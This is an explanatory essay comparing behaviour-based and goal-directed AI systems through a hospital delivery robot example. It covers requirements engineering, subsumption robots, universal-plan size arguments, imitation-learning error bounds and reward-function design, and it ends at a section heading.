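# Why AI that pursues goals is harder to specify and build than AI that follows set behaviours

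## Two ways to tell a machine what to do

A designer can specify a machine's behaviour or its goal. Specifying behaviour means fixing, by rules or examples, what the machine does in each kind of situation. An arm on an assembly line, for example, repeats a path that an engineer programmed. Specifying a goal means stating a result and leaving the machine to find actions that achieve it. The programmers of a chess engine define winning and write a search method, and the engine then finds moves that none of them thought of. Engineers use both approaches, often in the same product. Many researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, think that goals are harder to get right than behaviours, and that a mistake in a goal becomes more serious as the machine becomes more capable.

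Suppose a hospital buys a robot to carry medicine from the pharmacy to the wards. One version follows a line on the floor, stops when something is in the way, and rings a bell at each ward door. (Rodney Brooks built a well-known family of robots that worked roughly this way in the 1980s.) The other version has a map, a clock and a list of deliveries, and is told to get every ward its medicine by nine, but not which corridors to take.

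On most mornings the two robots appear to behave the same way. But when a porter leaves a linen cart on the line, the line-follower stops and waits, as its designer specified, and the wards get their medicine late. The other robot takes a different corridor. The line-follower is a *behaviour-based system*, one whose designer fixes what it does in each kind of situation. The other is a *goal-directed system*, which chooses actions by predicting how well they will bring about a stated result.

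### The two designs in notation

Both robots have a *policy*, a mapping from what a system observes to what it does. In the line-follower, the designer supplies the policy directly:

$$a = \pi(o)$$

Here $o$ is the sensor data, $a$ is the action, and $\pi$ is the set of rules: if the line curves left, steer left; if something stands within half a metre, stop. The designer could also get $\pi$ through *imitation learning*, by recording human porters and training the robot to do what they did in the same situation.

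The goal-directed robot needs two further parts. One is an *objective*, which is whatever the system's choices are scored against. An objective can be a goal state, an instruction in plain language, or a *reward function*: a rule that gives a number to each step or state, whose total the system is trained to make large. (One point for each ward that has its medicine at nine would do for a start.) The other part is a *world model*, which predicts what will follow from an action. The robot then picks its action like this:

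$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \; \mathbb{E}_M\,[\,U \mid o, a'\,]$$

In words, the robot uses the model $M$ to estimate how likely each outcome of each available action $a'$ is. It then averages the outcomes' scores $U$ for each action, weighted by likelihood, and takes the action with the highest average. Suppose it is 8:40, one ward is still waiting, and the cart blocks the corridor. The score is 1 if every ward has its medicine by nine and 0 otherwise. The model gives a 30 per cent chance that somebody moves the cart in time and an 80 per cent chance that a detour by the service lift works. The expected values are 0.3 for waiting and 0.8 for the detour, so the robot takes the lift, although its program contains no rule about lifts.

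The maximising formula is also a policy, since it turns every observation into an action. The two approaches differ in where that mapping comes from, though even this distinction is not always clear. For example, a team might train a policy with *reinforcement learning*, a trial-and-error method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward, and then install the finished policy in a robot that has no model or planner. In that case, the objective shaped the policy during training, before the robot reached the hospital.

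### Who works out the behaviour

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that establishes what a system is for, has a precise account of the step between a wanted result and a machine's behaviour. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, separate three kinds of statement. A requirement $R$ describes how the customer would like the world to be. A specification $S$ describes what the machine does at the point where it touches the world. Domain knowledge $K$ covers the facts that hold whatever the machine does. (The 1995 paper writes $E$ for these facts; $K$ is the letter in the two researchers' later work.) The engineer's job is to find an $S$ such that

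$$K, S \vdash R$$

which means that $R$ follows by proof from $K$ and $S$ together. $K$ and $S$ must also be consistent with each other. Otherwise, as Jureta (2015) notes in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, the proof is worthless, because anything at all follows from a contradiction.

Jackson and Zave's worked example is a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, and nobody who has paid to be kept out by the turnstile. The controlling computer cannot act on these requirements directly, because it can only lock and unlock the turnstile. It gets a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, but not when a visitor enters.

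So the designer looks for facts about the turnstile that close the gap. Every entry requires a push, and each push admits only one visitor. Entries therefore never outnumber pushes, so the computer can keep entries from outnumbering coins by keeping pushes from outnumbering coins. It can do this because a locked barrier does not move, but it has to lock the barrier before the push, since a barrier pushed halfway keeps turning by itself. Hydraulic damping puts at least 760 milliseconds between one push and the next, so the computer has that long to lock the barrier once the credit runs out. Under the specification, it has 250 milliseconds to unlock the barrier after a coin. A programmer can implement these rules without knowing anything about zoos.

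The line-following robot depends on the same kind of argument, even if its designer never wrote it out. $S$ consists of the instructions to leave at eight, follow the line, stop for obstacles and ring the bell. $K$ consists of the statements that the line passes every ward, a nurse answers the bell, the corridors are clear at that hour and the round takes fifty minutes. Together they imply $R$, that every ward has its medicine by nine. The linen cart makes one statement in $K$ false, so the argument no longer guarantees $R$, even though the robot still satisfies $S$.

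Jackson and Zave also give three rules that separate a specification from a wish. A specification mentions only events that the machine shares with its surroundings, constrains only events that the machine controls, and never refers to the future. "Every ward has its medicine by nine" breaks all three. The robot may sense that its drawer is empty, but not where the medicine went. Nurses and lifts control part of the outcome, and the deadline is still in the future when the robot has to act. Either the designer or the machine must therefore turn the sentence into behaviour. A designer who specifies behaviour does this in advance, with time to measure the hydraulic damping, whereas a machine given a goal does it from its world model each time it acts.

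There is an objection to saying that the machine derives $S$ from $R$. *Requirements-Aware Systems*, a research agenda for software that adapts to changing conditions, proposed that a running system should contain its requirements and reason about them. In *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, Chopra (2012) rejects this family of ideas as confused. He argues that such a system contains "a declarative program to a planning-based execution engine". The requirement is what the customer wanted, and it stays outside the machine.

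Chopra seems right about this. The robot works from a written goal $G$ that stands in for $R$, and from a model $M$ that stands in for $K$. Either can be a poor substitute. A wrong $M$ will sometimes show up as a failed prediction, such as when the robot expects a door to open and it doesn't, but a wrong $G$ produces no such signal because the robot scores everything against $G$.

Chopra goes further, saying that a system cannot adapt to a contingency its engineers did not build it to handle. In his design for adaptive software, engineers prepare several pairs, $(K_1, S_1)$, $(K_2, S_2)$ and so on, each a solution for the same $R$, and a controller switches to whichever pair fits present conditions. The hospital might have one routine for days when the lift works and another for days when it does not. If no pair fits, the controller keeps using the current one. This is still a behaviour-based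 system, with a longer list of behaviours. Chopra's claim looks too strong for planners, though, because a planner can combine a lift, a back stair and a side door into a route that no engineer listed. Still, a planner whose model contains no stairs will never plan to use them.

Having the machine do the derivation also changes the result. An engineer can check a proof of $K, S \vdash R$ by looking at one specification alone. Jureta points out that finding the best specification, and not just an adequate one, requires comparing candidates, and he argues that adaptive systems pose this second kind of problem. The robot's $\arg\max$ makes such a comparison among actions, and it returns the best one available even if that action has a 30 per cent chance of success.

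### Telling the two apart

Every system maximises something, so maximisation alone cannot distinguish a goal-directed system from a behaviour-based one. For any policy, we can define a utility function (a function that gives a number to each possible course of events) that scores 1 whenever the system does what the policy dictates and 0 whenever it does anything else. A system that follows the policy maximises this function perfectly. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, uses this observation in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* to argue that theorems about rational choice cannot by themselves show that an advanced AI would pursue goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) disputes that conclusion but accepts the observation, and illustrates it with a creature that only twitches.

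One reply is to restrict what the utility function may be about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* allows only utility over final states of the world, so the claim that a system maximises utility can be false. If we score the line-follower only on where the medicine is at nine, it is not maximising utility when it sits behind a linen cart with a clear corridor beside it. But somebody has to choose the restriction, and that choice determines in advance which systems count as maximising utility.

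Shah's own proposal, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, is that a system is goal-directed if an observer can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. He compares two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One searches through the possible continuations for the best move under the rules, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the table program keeps making three in a row and loses to almost anyone.

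A ward at the hospital moves to another floor over the weekend, and on Monday somebody updates the map and the delivery list. If we assume that each robot's goal is to get medicine to the wards by nine, we correctly predict that the planning robot will go to the new floor. But we get the line-follower wrong, because it will stop at the old door and ring. We can better predict what the line-follower will do by reading its rules.

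Under this test, goal-directedness is a matter of degree, because knowing a system's goal may let us predict its behaviour across many changes or only a few. A robot that steers round carts but cannot cope with a broken lift falls in between. The test also depends on behaviour rather than internal mechanism. Shah notes that searching over actions is not enough to make a system goal-directed, because a program could search for actions whose names begin with the letter A. He adds that such a search is not necessary either, because people pursue goals without any single goal written into the brain that selects their actions.

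He admits that he has no theory of which goals should count, and that "follow this table" has to be ruled out by hand. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise the same problem in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They ask how anyone could distinguish a system directed at one goal from a system directed at a slightly more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match and winning it within a set time. Likewise, "medicine by nine" and "medicine by nine, without using the patients' lift" predict the same behaviour until the morning when the patients' lift is the only quick way up. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness reflects how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective property of the system. They direct this conclusion at attempts to quantify goal-directedness, such as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It matters less to an engineer than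 it might seem, because whether a robot will go to the new floor is a definite question even if how goal-directed the robot is isn't.

Being goal-directed is also different from being able to act. Route-finding software searches for the best way to a destination but only displays it. By contrast, a robot trained to imitate recordings of porters opens doors, calls lifts and hands over medicine, though nobody had to give it an objective about medicine. Its training instead scored it on how well it matched the porters.

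The porters themselves were trying to get medicine to the wards, so an imitator that copies them well in situations outside the recordings may have to reproduce whatever reasoning led to their actions, including the goal. The prediction test would show this if it happened. The example still shows that a designer can get a machine to act without building it around a goal.

### What "harder" can mean

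A system can be harder to specify, harder to build, or harder to check, and one kind of difficulty is weak evidence of the others. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, describes a lift whose owner wants it to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An engineer can formalise this requirement in a line, and an observer riding in the lift could easily see whether it was met. But no controller can meet it with conventional lift equipment, because the equipment can't distinguish between passengers.

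An instruction can instead be easy to write but hard to check. Chopra contrasts a rule that a firm shall order goods within two days of an authorised request with a rule that it shall order them "as soon as possible". A programmer could build something to follow either rule, but only a breach of the two-day rule can be proved, because no delay, however long, proves that a faster order was possible. "By nine" can be checked in the same way, but "promptly" could not be.

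The hospital's goal is shorter to write than the line-follower's rules, but the robot that pursues it needs more parts. It is less obvious which robot is easier to check. Jackson observes that software can satisfy its specification while the results in the world are disastrous, so even a behaviour-based system needs checks on both whether the machine does $S$ and whether doing $S$ brings about $R$. A technician can do much of the check on $S$ in a workshop, using a strip of tape and a cardboard box. For the goal-directed robot, nobody wrote down an $S$ to test against. The technician can confirm that the planner picks the highest-scoring action according to its model, but someone has to visit the wards to find out whether they have the right medicine.

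## Building from specified behaviours, and where that stops working

In the mid-1980s, most researchers split a mobile robot's control program into a part that modelled the world from sensor readings, a part that planned, and a part that carried out the plan. As Gat recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), planning and modelling turned out to be very hard, and the world often changed before a plan was ready. Rodney Brooks, at MIT, left the planner out. His *subsumption architecture* builds a robot from layers of behaviour, each connecting sensors to motors. It became the best-known attempt to get useful work from a robot with no stated goal in its program.

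### Allen, layer by layer

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen. It had sonar sensors to measure distances and an odometer to track its own movement.

Allen's lowest layer avoids obstacles by treating each sonar echo as a push away from whatever caused it, with a strength that falls with the square of the distance. A chair one metre to the left pushes Allen rightwards with strength 1, and a wall two metres to the right pushes it back with strength 1/4, leaving a net push of 3/4 to the right. If the net push is large enough, Allen moves that way. A separate reflex halts the robot if something is directly ahead while it is moving forward. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurried away without hitting anything.

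Brooks then added a wandering layer. About every ten seconds, it picks a random heading and adds it to the push from the obstacles. The result replaces the avoidance layer's steering command, while the halt reflex still works as before. The top layer uses the sonar to look for distant places and steers Allen towards them, overriding the random heading. Allen also adds this new heading to the push from the obstacles, so it does not travel exactly where the top layer steers it. The top layer therefore has to check the odometer and send corrections.

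An upper layer takes control by sending messages along one of the lower layer's wires, where they replace the lower layer's own messages. In most of the later robots, each replacement lasted two clock ticks of 0.04 seconds each, so if the upper layer stopped sending, the lower layer's messages got through again within a tenth of a second.

This made the robots easy to build and test, because Brooks's group had a complete, working robot after adding each layer. Allen could dodge people before it could wander. If it had started hitting chairs when Brooks added wandering, he would have known to check the new layer first. The group built Genghis, a six-legged walker, in the same way. They got it to stand, then to walk without sensing anything, then to cope with rough ground, and they never altered a part that already worked. Brooks reports that debugging was little trouble, since anyone could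 watch the robot and see what it was doing. The programs could also be tiny. Tom and Jerry were two toy cars that avoided obstacles, wandered and chased moving things. Each had four one-bit sensors and ran on a single chip of 256 logic gates.

None of these robots had a written objective. In Brooks's account, their apparent pursuit of goals came from parts that had no goals. His most ambitious example was Herbert, which roamed an office and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Herbert's vision system lined the robot up with a can but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to move when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could hand Herbert a can, and the arm would retract with it as usual. Brooks considered this an advantage because the program made no predictions that an unexpected event could contradict.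 But an observer who assumed that Herbert was after cans would sometimes predict its behaviour wrongly, since the hand would also close on a stapler.

### Where the layers ran out

Herbert was also very unreliable. Gat found no record of it completing a can retrieval without a fault, and by 1998 no other subsumption robot had matched its abilities. He quotes another engineer, Hartley, who thought the problem was that upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones. A small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, could then mean redesigning the whole controller. This is still consistent with the story of Genghis, because adding a layer on top is easy as long as nobody needs to change the layers underneath. Brooks himself listed combining more than about a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem.

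In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) objected more generally that a creature without concepts would be limited in what it could do. Having a concept, in his sense, means being able to pick out a property that different things share and combine it with other such properties, including in situations that haven't happened.

Kirsh accepts much of Brooks's position. He says activity can do without concepts if the surroundings provide enough cues at each moment and no tempting move has irreversible bad effects. A jigsaw puzzle takes careful looking but hardly any thought, because the pieces on the table determine whether a piece fits and no correct placement spoils a later one. Even making tea for guests fails to meet these conditions. Someone has to work out how many cups to bring, and a sensible arrangement of the tray depends on the things not yet on it and on the route to the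 parlour. Kirsh also lists tasks that require predicting what other people will do, preparing for events beyond sensor range, or following advice given from someone else's point of view.

Behaviour-based robots also have difficulty handling failure. A radio repairer whose usual fixes don't work reasons about what might be causing the fault. A behaviour-based robot has only a small stock of fallback responses, and the same visible failure can need a different response each time. Kirsh notes that the designer could foresee the cases and build in the answers, but the machine would then only be storing the results of the designer's conceptual work.

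It is hard to say how much ordinary activity this covers, and Kirsh admits that parts of his case rest on intuition. The dispute is also complicated by one of Brooks's own robots, Toto, which a member of his group programmed. Toto assigned a small behaviour to each landmark it found and linked the behaviours for neighbouring landmarks. When a person pressed a button to choose a destination, activation spread from that landmark through the links and guided the robot there. Toto could therefore head for places it could not sense, but by then it contained a map and a destination, even if no central program held them.

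Other groups added a planner. Gat describes two small robots, Tooth and Rocky III, that reliably found objects and brought them back over dozens of trials. But giving them a different task required rewriting the control program. Around 1990, at least three groups responded with much the same design, in which fast reactive behaviours run at the bottom, a slow planner runs at the top, and a sequencer between them chooses which behaviours are active.

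### Counting the situations

Kirsh gives the example of a robot hand that looks up the right grasp for every object. The table would have to cover shape, hardness, smoothness and weight, and he thought it would be enormous. Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* (1989) had already estimated the size of such tables. He was criticising the *universal plan*, Marcel Schoppers's name for a function that assigns an action to every situation a machine could be in. The machine looks up its current situation in the table and takes the action listed there.

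Suppose the machine has $n$ sensors that each give a yes-or-no reading. Ginsberg assumes that every combination of readings can occur and that the readings together determine the right action. There are then $2^n$ situations. Tom and Jerry, with four one-bit sensors, could get only 16 combinations at any moment. For the hospital robot, the readings might show whether the lift works, whether a given ward door is open, whether a bed blocks the east corridor and whether the battery is low. Twenty such readings are not many for a building with several floors.

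A table does not have to be stored row by row, because a clever circuit can exploit whatever the rows have in common. Ginsberg therefore counted circuits. Suppose there are $a$ possible actions, and that the plan may switch on any combination of them. The number of different universal plans is

$$(2^a)^{2^n}$$

and the number of circuits with $g$ two-input gates is at most

$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+a}$$

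The 16 is the number of kinds of two-input gate. The other factor arises because each of the $2g$ gate inputs and $a$ outputs connects to one of $g+n$ sources. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size. For the simplest case, in which the plan only decides whether to act at all ($a=1$), taking logarithms gives the condition

$$4g + (2g+1)\log_2(g+n) \;\ge\; 2^n$$

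Solving it for $g$ gives the gate counts below. The last column shows how long a designer would need to fill in the table at one entry per second without stopping.

| Yes-or-no readings | Situations | Gates for a typical table | Time to fill it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 31,000 | 12 days |
| 40 | 1,099,511,627,776 | about 15 billion | about 35,000 years |

Ginsberg puts the number of gates on the order of $2^n$. The inequality gives something closer to $2^n/2n$, which still grows exponentially. Settling for a roughly correct action doesn't help much either, since these figures are for a machine that only decides whether to move.

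Ginsberg's main concern was storage, and he set aside the effort of working out the entries. Today that effort is probably the bigger concern. A table with a trillion one-byte entries fits on an ordinary disk, but nobody could write or check that many entries by hand.

The argument also has a gap, which Ginsberg partly acknowledges. A computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates, so the same count would seem to show that planning is impossible too. He answers that people manage to figure out what to do, and that a program could presumably do the same. A better answer is that the count applies to a *typical* table, one drawn at random from all possible tables, and a robot that behaves at random is not what anyone wants to build. If a short planning program can compute the right action in every situation, the table of right actions is not typical, because the program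 is a short description of it. We therefore cannot tell from counting alone whether the table for a real task is large.

### Rules that cover many situations

Schoppers pressed this point in his first reply, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), which treats stored responses as a cache that takes up space so that the machine can choose a response faster. He found both extremes of this trade-off undesirable, and thought it worth using more space than Ginsberg would. Their positions were closer than the tone of the debate suggests. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg distinguishes plans that specify an action for every situation, to which his counting argument applies, from caches that mostly store the results of earlier planning.

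In a later reply, *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) objects that sensor readings are not independent. The hospital robot will never find the lift both without power and moving, so many of the $2^n$ combinations cannot occur. If only $w$ combinations can occur, the average plan size grows as $w/\log w$, which is smaller but could still be huge.

Rules with variables can shrink a plan even more. Planning researchers often use *Blocks World*, a toy problem in which a robot arm stacks blocks on a table. With $N$ blocks there are about $N^N$ arrangements, but Schoppers found that his universal plans for the problem grew only as $N^3$. For nine blocks, $N^N$ is 387,420,489 and $N^3$ is 729. The plans stay small because one rule, such as "if block $x$ has to move and something is on top of it, clear $x$ first", applies to every block. The machine works out which block $x$ stands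 for when it uses the rule.

Schoppers also derived an estimate that is not specific to blocks. A plan with variables should grow as

$$\left(\frac{w}{\log w}\right)^{1/\log_p\left(p+(b-1)v\right)}$$

where $p$ is the number of preconditions per action, $v$ is how many of them bring in a new variable, and $b$ is the number of things each variable could stand for. With no new variables the exponent is 1 and there is no saving. With three preconditions, one new variable and twenty candidates for it, the exponent is about 0.36, which turns a billion into something under two thousand. (These are growth rates, so the constants could shift the figures a lot.)

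Ginsberg had already chosen a harder-looking case, in which nine blocks have to spell "fruitcake". He pointed out that an earlier universal plan for it worked only because its author gave the robot special sensors, including one that did the planning itself by reporting which block to move next. But Blocks World is also unusually forgiving. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* shows that finding some plan is easy, while finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. The easy way is to put every block on the table and then build the stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block and needs very few rules.

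### A limit that structure does not remove

Some structured problems almost certainly have no compact table. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström prove that, unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses, some planning problems have no universal plan that meets three conditions. The plan's size must grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, it must choose each action in polynomial time, and it must eventually reach the goal from every state where the goal is reachable. The polynomial hierarchy is a ladder of classes of computational problems, and most computer scientists believe that its levels are distinct.

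The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a planning problem. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. In the planning version, the machine can set each variable to true or false once, and it can tick off a clause when one of its conditions holds. The goal is to tick every possible clause, and those that don't appear in a particular puzzle start out ticked. All puzzles with $n$ variables therefore share the same actions and goal, and differ only in the starting state.

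A universal plan for that goal would solve all these puzzles. The machine would follow the plan for at most $8n^3+2n$ steps, and the puzzle would have a solution exactly when the plan reached the goal. If the plan were both small and fast, it would be a small, fast solver for 3SAT. Karp and Lipton had already shown that having such a solver for every $n$ would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse.

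The proof uses fairly simple planning problems, in which each action has at most two preconditions, no action undoes anything, and the solutions are short. Jonsson and Bäckström add that the result holds even with variables of the kind Schoppers used. They also cite Bart Selman's theorem that, again under a standard assumption, even Blocks World has goals for which no small, fast plan always takes the shortest route.

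If we give up either small size or speed, the difficulty disappears. An exponentially large decision tree can give the right action quickly. A small planner can search for the shortest solution, carry out its first step and search again, although this may take exponential time. The hard cases are therefore still hard for a planner, which needs less storage than the tree but more computing time. Jonsson and Bäckström warn against reading their result too negatively. They expect many useful classes of problem to have small, fast plans, and such plans to do well where conditions change quickly.

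Ginsberg's final position was also milder than his title. He accepted preparing responses for every reasonably likely contingency, and even for vaguely likely ones, but thought it impractical to prepare for everything. He borrowed an example from Schoppers, in which a baby keeps knocking over the blocks. A person might carry both blocks at once, or lock the baby in the bathroom, though whether that is a good idea depends partly on whose baby it is.

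### Specifying behaviour by example

A designer can avoid writing the table by having someone demonstrate the task. The simplest form of imitation learning, *behaviour cloning*, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's recorded actions. The policy can then respond to situations that are similar but not identical to the recorded ones. The trouble is that the policy's own actions affect which situations come next.

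Suppose the hospital robot has learnt to steer from recordings of porters. At each step on the porters' own routes, it has a chance $\varepsilon$ of doing something they would not have done. A run lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Until its first mistake, the robot is on ground that the recordings cover. After that it may be heading for a wall, which no porter ever did while recording, so in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$, and the expected total is at most

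$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, this comes to 5.05. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the total would be $\varepsilon T = 0.1$.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound of this kind, $\varepsilon T^2$, which is 10 in the example. It is twice as large because they treat $\varepsilon$ as an average over the run, so all the errors could fall on the first step. The robot would then have a 10 per cent chance of going wrong immediately and losing all 100 steps. The bound describes the worst case, and a robot that drifts a little and comes back will do much better.

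Corrections can reduce this problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a method called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The robot first learns from ordinary demonstrations, then drives by itself while the demonstrator gives the right action for each state it reaches. The designer adds these answers to the data, retrains the robot, and repeats the process. After a few rounds, the data include examples of the robot heading for a wall, along with the actions that would steer it away.

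If $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the states that the robot itself reaches, the extra cost compared with the demonstrator is at most

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove this by imagining that the robot drives for the first few steps and the demonstrator for the rest, then moving the handover one step later at a time. Each move adds at most $u$ times the chance of a wrong action, and there are $T$ moves. If a porter can correct a mistake almost immediately, $u$ is about 1 and the bound on the extra cost is 0.1. If one wrong turn ruins the run, $u$ is about 100 and the bound is back at 10. So corrections help most when mistakes are recoverable, and somebody has to be available to give them.

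### How much the corrections are worth

For more than a decade, many researchers took this as evidence that plain imitation gets disproportionately worse as tasks get longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the decline is smaller.

Suppose a demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state. The learner and the demonstrator follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance $\rho$ of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$, the learner earns at most $R\rho$ less than the demonstrator on average, because only runs with a disagreement can lose reward, and each can lose at most $R$.

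What matters, then, is how fast $\rho$ falls with more demonstrations. The older analysis shows that $n$ demonstrations bring the error *per step* down to roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner chooses between. It then multiplies by $T$ to get a bound on $\rho$. Foster and colleagues show that a common training rule, the *logarithmic loss*, brings $\rho$ itself down to roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$. (This loss penalises the learner heavily for giving a low probability to what the demonstrator did.) The factor of $T$ disappears, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

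$$\text{loss} \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With one point at stake on each step, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the run, whereas the older bound grew with its square. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, since a robot with an error rate of 0.001 per step has a $\rho$ of up to 0.1 and can still lose 10 points out of 100. Under the new result, though, the same number of demonstrations may give a much smaller $\rho$ than people thought. If $\rho$ is 0.001, the loss is at most 0.1 points.

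The result holds only if the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$, the quadratic dependence on $T$ returns, and corrections help again. Finally, the demonstrator must be consistent. If porters pass a parked bed sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, and corrections do not help in general. Foster and colleagues also tried behaviour cloning on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Longer runs did not increase the loss as a share of the possible reward. They still think corrections probably have real benefits in practice that current theory is too coarse to capture.

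The bound is useless for motors that take continuous commands, because a learner's steering angle will practically never match a porter's to the last decimal place, so $\rho$ is close to 1. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes a more technical version of this objection. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of learning methods, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the demonstrations are infinitely long. If a sideways error grows by 10 per cent at each step, one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps. This is another worst case, and the simulated walker, which uses continuous commands, showed no such growth. The remedies in the title of the action-chunking paper are to have the robot commit to a short sequence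 of actions at a time, and to collect data that stray from the demonstrator's usual path.

### When specified behaviour is cheap

The effort needed to specify a machine's behaviour depends more on how many different responses it needs than on how many situations it can meet. A hospital corridor contains thousands of positions, but one steering rule covers them all, and a technician can test it in an afternoon. A policy trained on porters benefits similarly from using the same parameters at every step. This kind of regularity kept Schoppers's plans small. Tom and Jerry needed little of it because they had few sensor readings to respond to.

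A hospital delivery robot's route is harder to specify when several lifts, doors and wards can each change independently. A closed door on the second floor may make the back stairs the best way up, unless the delivery is too heavy to carry, in which case the robot should wait for the lift. If many combinations like this need their own answer, somebody has to write, demonstrate or correct each one, and then test it. A designer can prepare for the likely combinations and have the robot stop and call a porter for the rest, which may be sufficient if the hospital has enough porters.

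## Writing a goal as a reward function

A designer who gives the robot a goal does not have to write an answer for every combination of broken lift and closed door, but does have to write down how much each outcome is worth. In reinforcement learning, this usually means writing a reward function $R$, whose value at each step can depend on the state before it ($s_t$), the action ($a_t$) and the state after it ($s_{t+1}$). The total over a whole run is the *return*:

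$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Most designers build $R$ as a weighted sum of features, such as deliveries made, people hit and battery charge used. They have to choose the features, the weights and the discount factor.

### Features, weights and time

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists features for a driverless car's reward function: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. A hospital robot would need a similar list, perhaps with noise at night added. Leaving a feature out gives it a weight of zero. If noise is left out, a route past sleeping patients scores higher than a quieter route that takes one second longer.

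It can also be hard to decide how to measure a feature. The obvious measure of progress is the share of the route covered. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops exactly halfway with a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both cover half the route on average, but the researchers say they would certainly prefer the second for their own commutes. By the same measure, a robot that abandons every delivery outside the second-floor lift scores the same as one that completes half of them.

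The weights have to put different kinds of outcomes on one scale. Breaking a traffic law might lead to a fine, a day in court or time in prison, with no obvious way to convert between them. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, since governments already put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. Even then, people affected by the robot may disagree about the prices. A patient waiting for painkillers would probably put a higher price on delay than a porter who has to share the corridor with it.

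Discounting can reverse a decision without anyone intending it. Suppose the robot acts ten times a second, a delivery one minute away earns a reward of 10, and each step subtracts 0.01 for battery use. Without discounting, the trip earns $10 - 6 = 4$ and is worth making. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the delivery is worth only about 0.02 and the battery penalties total about 1, so the best policy is to stay in the pharmacy. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* recommends leaving discounting out of any task with a definite end. Learning algorithms often discount anyway, because it makes training more stable.

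### The price of a collision

Suppose the designer settles on +10 for a delivery, −50 for hitting someone and 0 for standing still, which are numbers that Knox also uses. They rank the three outcomes correctly, but the robot rarely gets to choose between certain outcomes. If a trip ends in a collision with probability $q$ and in a delivery otherwise, its expected return is

$$10(1-q) - 50q = 10 - 60q$$

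which is zero when $q = 1/6$. A robot that hits someone on one trip in six therefore scores exactly as well as one that never moves. A robot that hits someone on one trip in ten does better than standing still, by 4 points a trip.

A policy that always delivers and never hits anyone would still score highest. The weights matter when no such policy is available, perhaps because the corridor is crowded or the sensors are poor. The designer can choose the penalty by working backwards from the risk the hospital would accept. With a penalty of $c$, the break-even collision probability is $q = 10/(10+c)$, so a limit of one collision in a million trips requires a penalty of 9,999,990.

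A penalty that large makes learning harder. An untrained robot hits things often, so almost any movement lowers its score, and it may learn to stay put before it learns to steer. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the robot improves. A different problem arises if the training software clips rewards to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a delivery scores 1 and a collision scores −1, so the break-even point moves to one collision in every two trips.

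The designer of the line-following robot never has to assign a numerical penalty to a collision. Its rule of stopping when something is within half a metre also trades speed for safety, but a technician can watch the robot stop, decide that it came too close, and change the distance. With a robot trained on a reward function, nobody can see the effect of changing the collision penalty from 50 to 500 until the robot is retrained.

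### Checking published rewards

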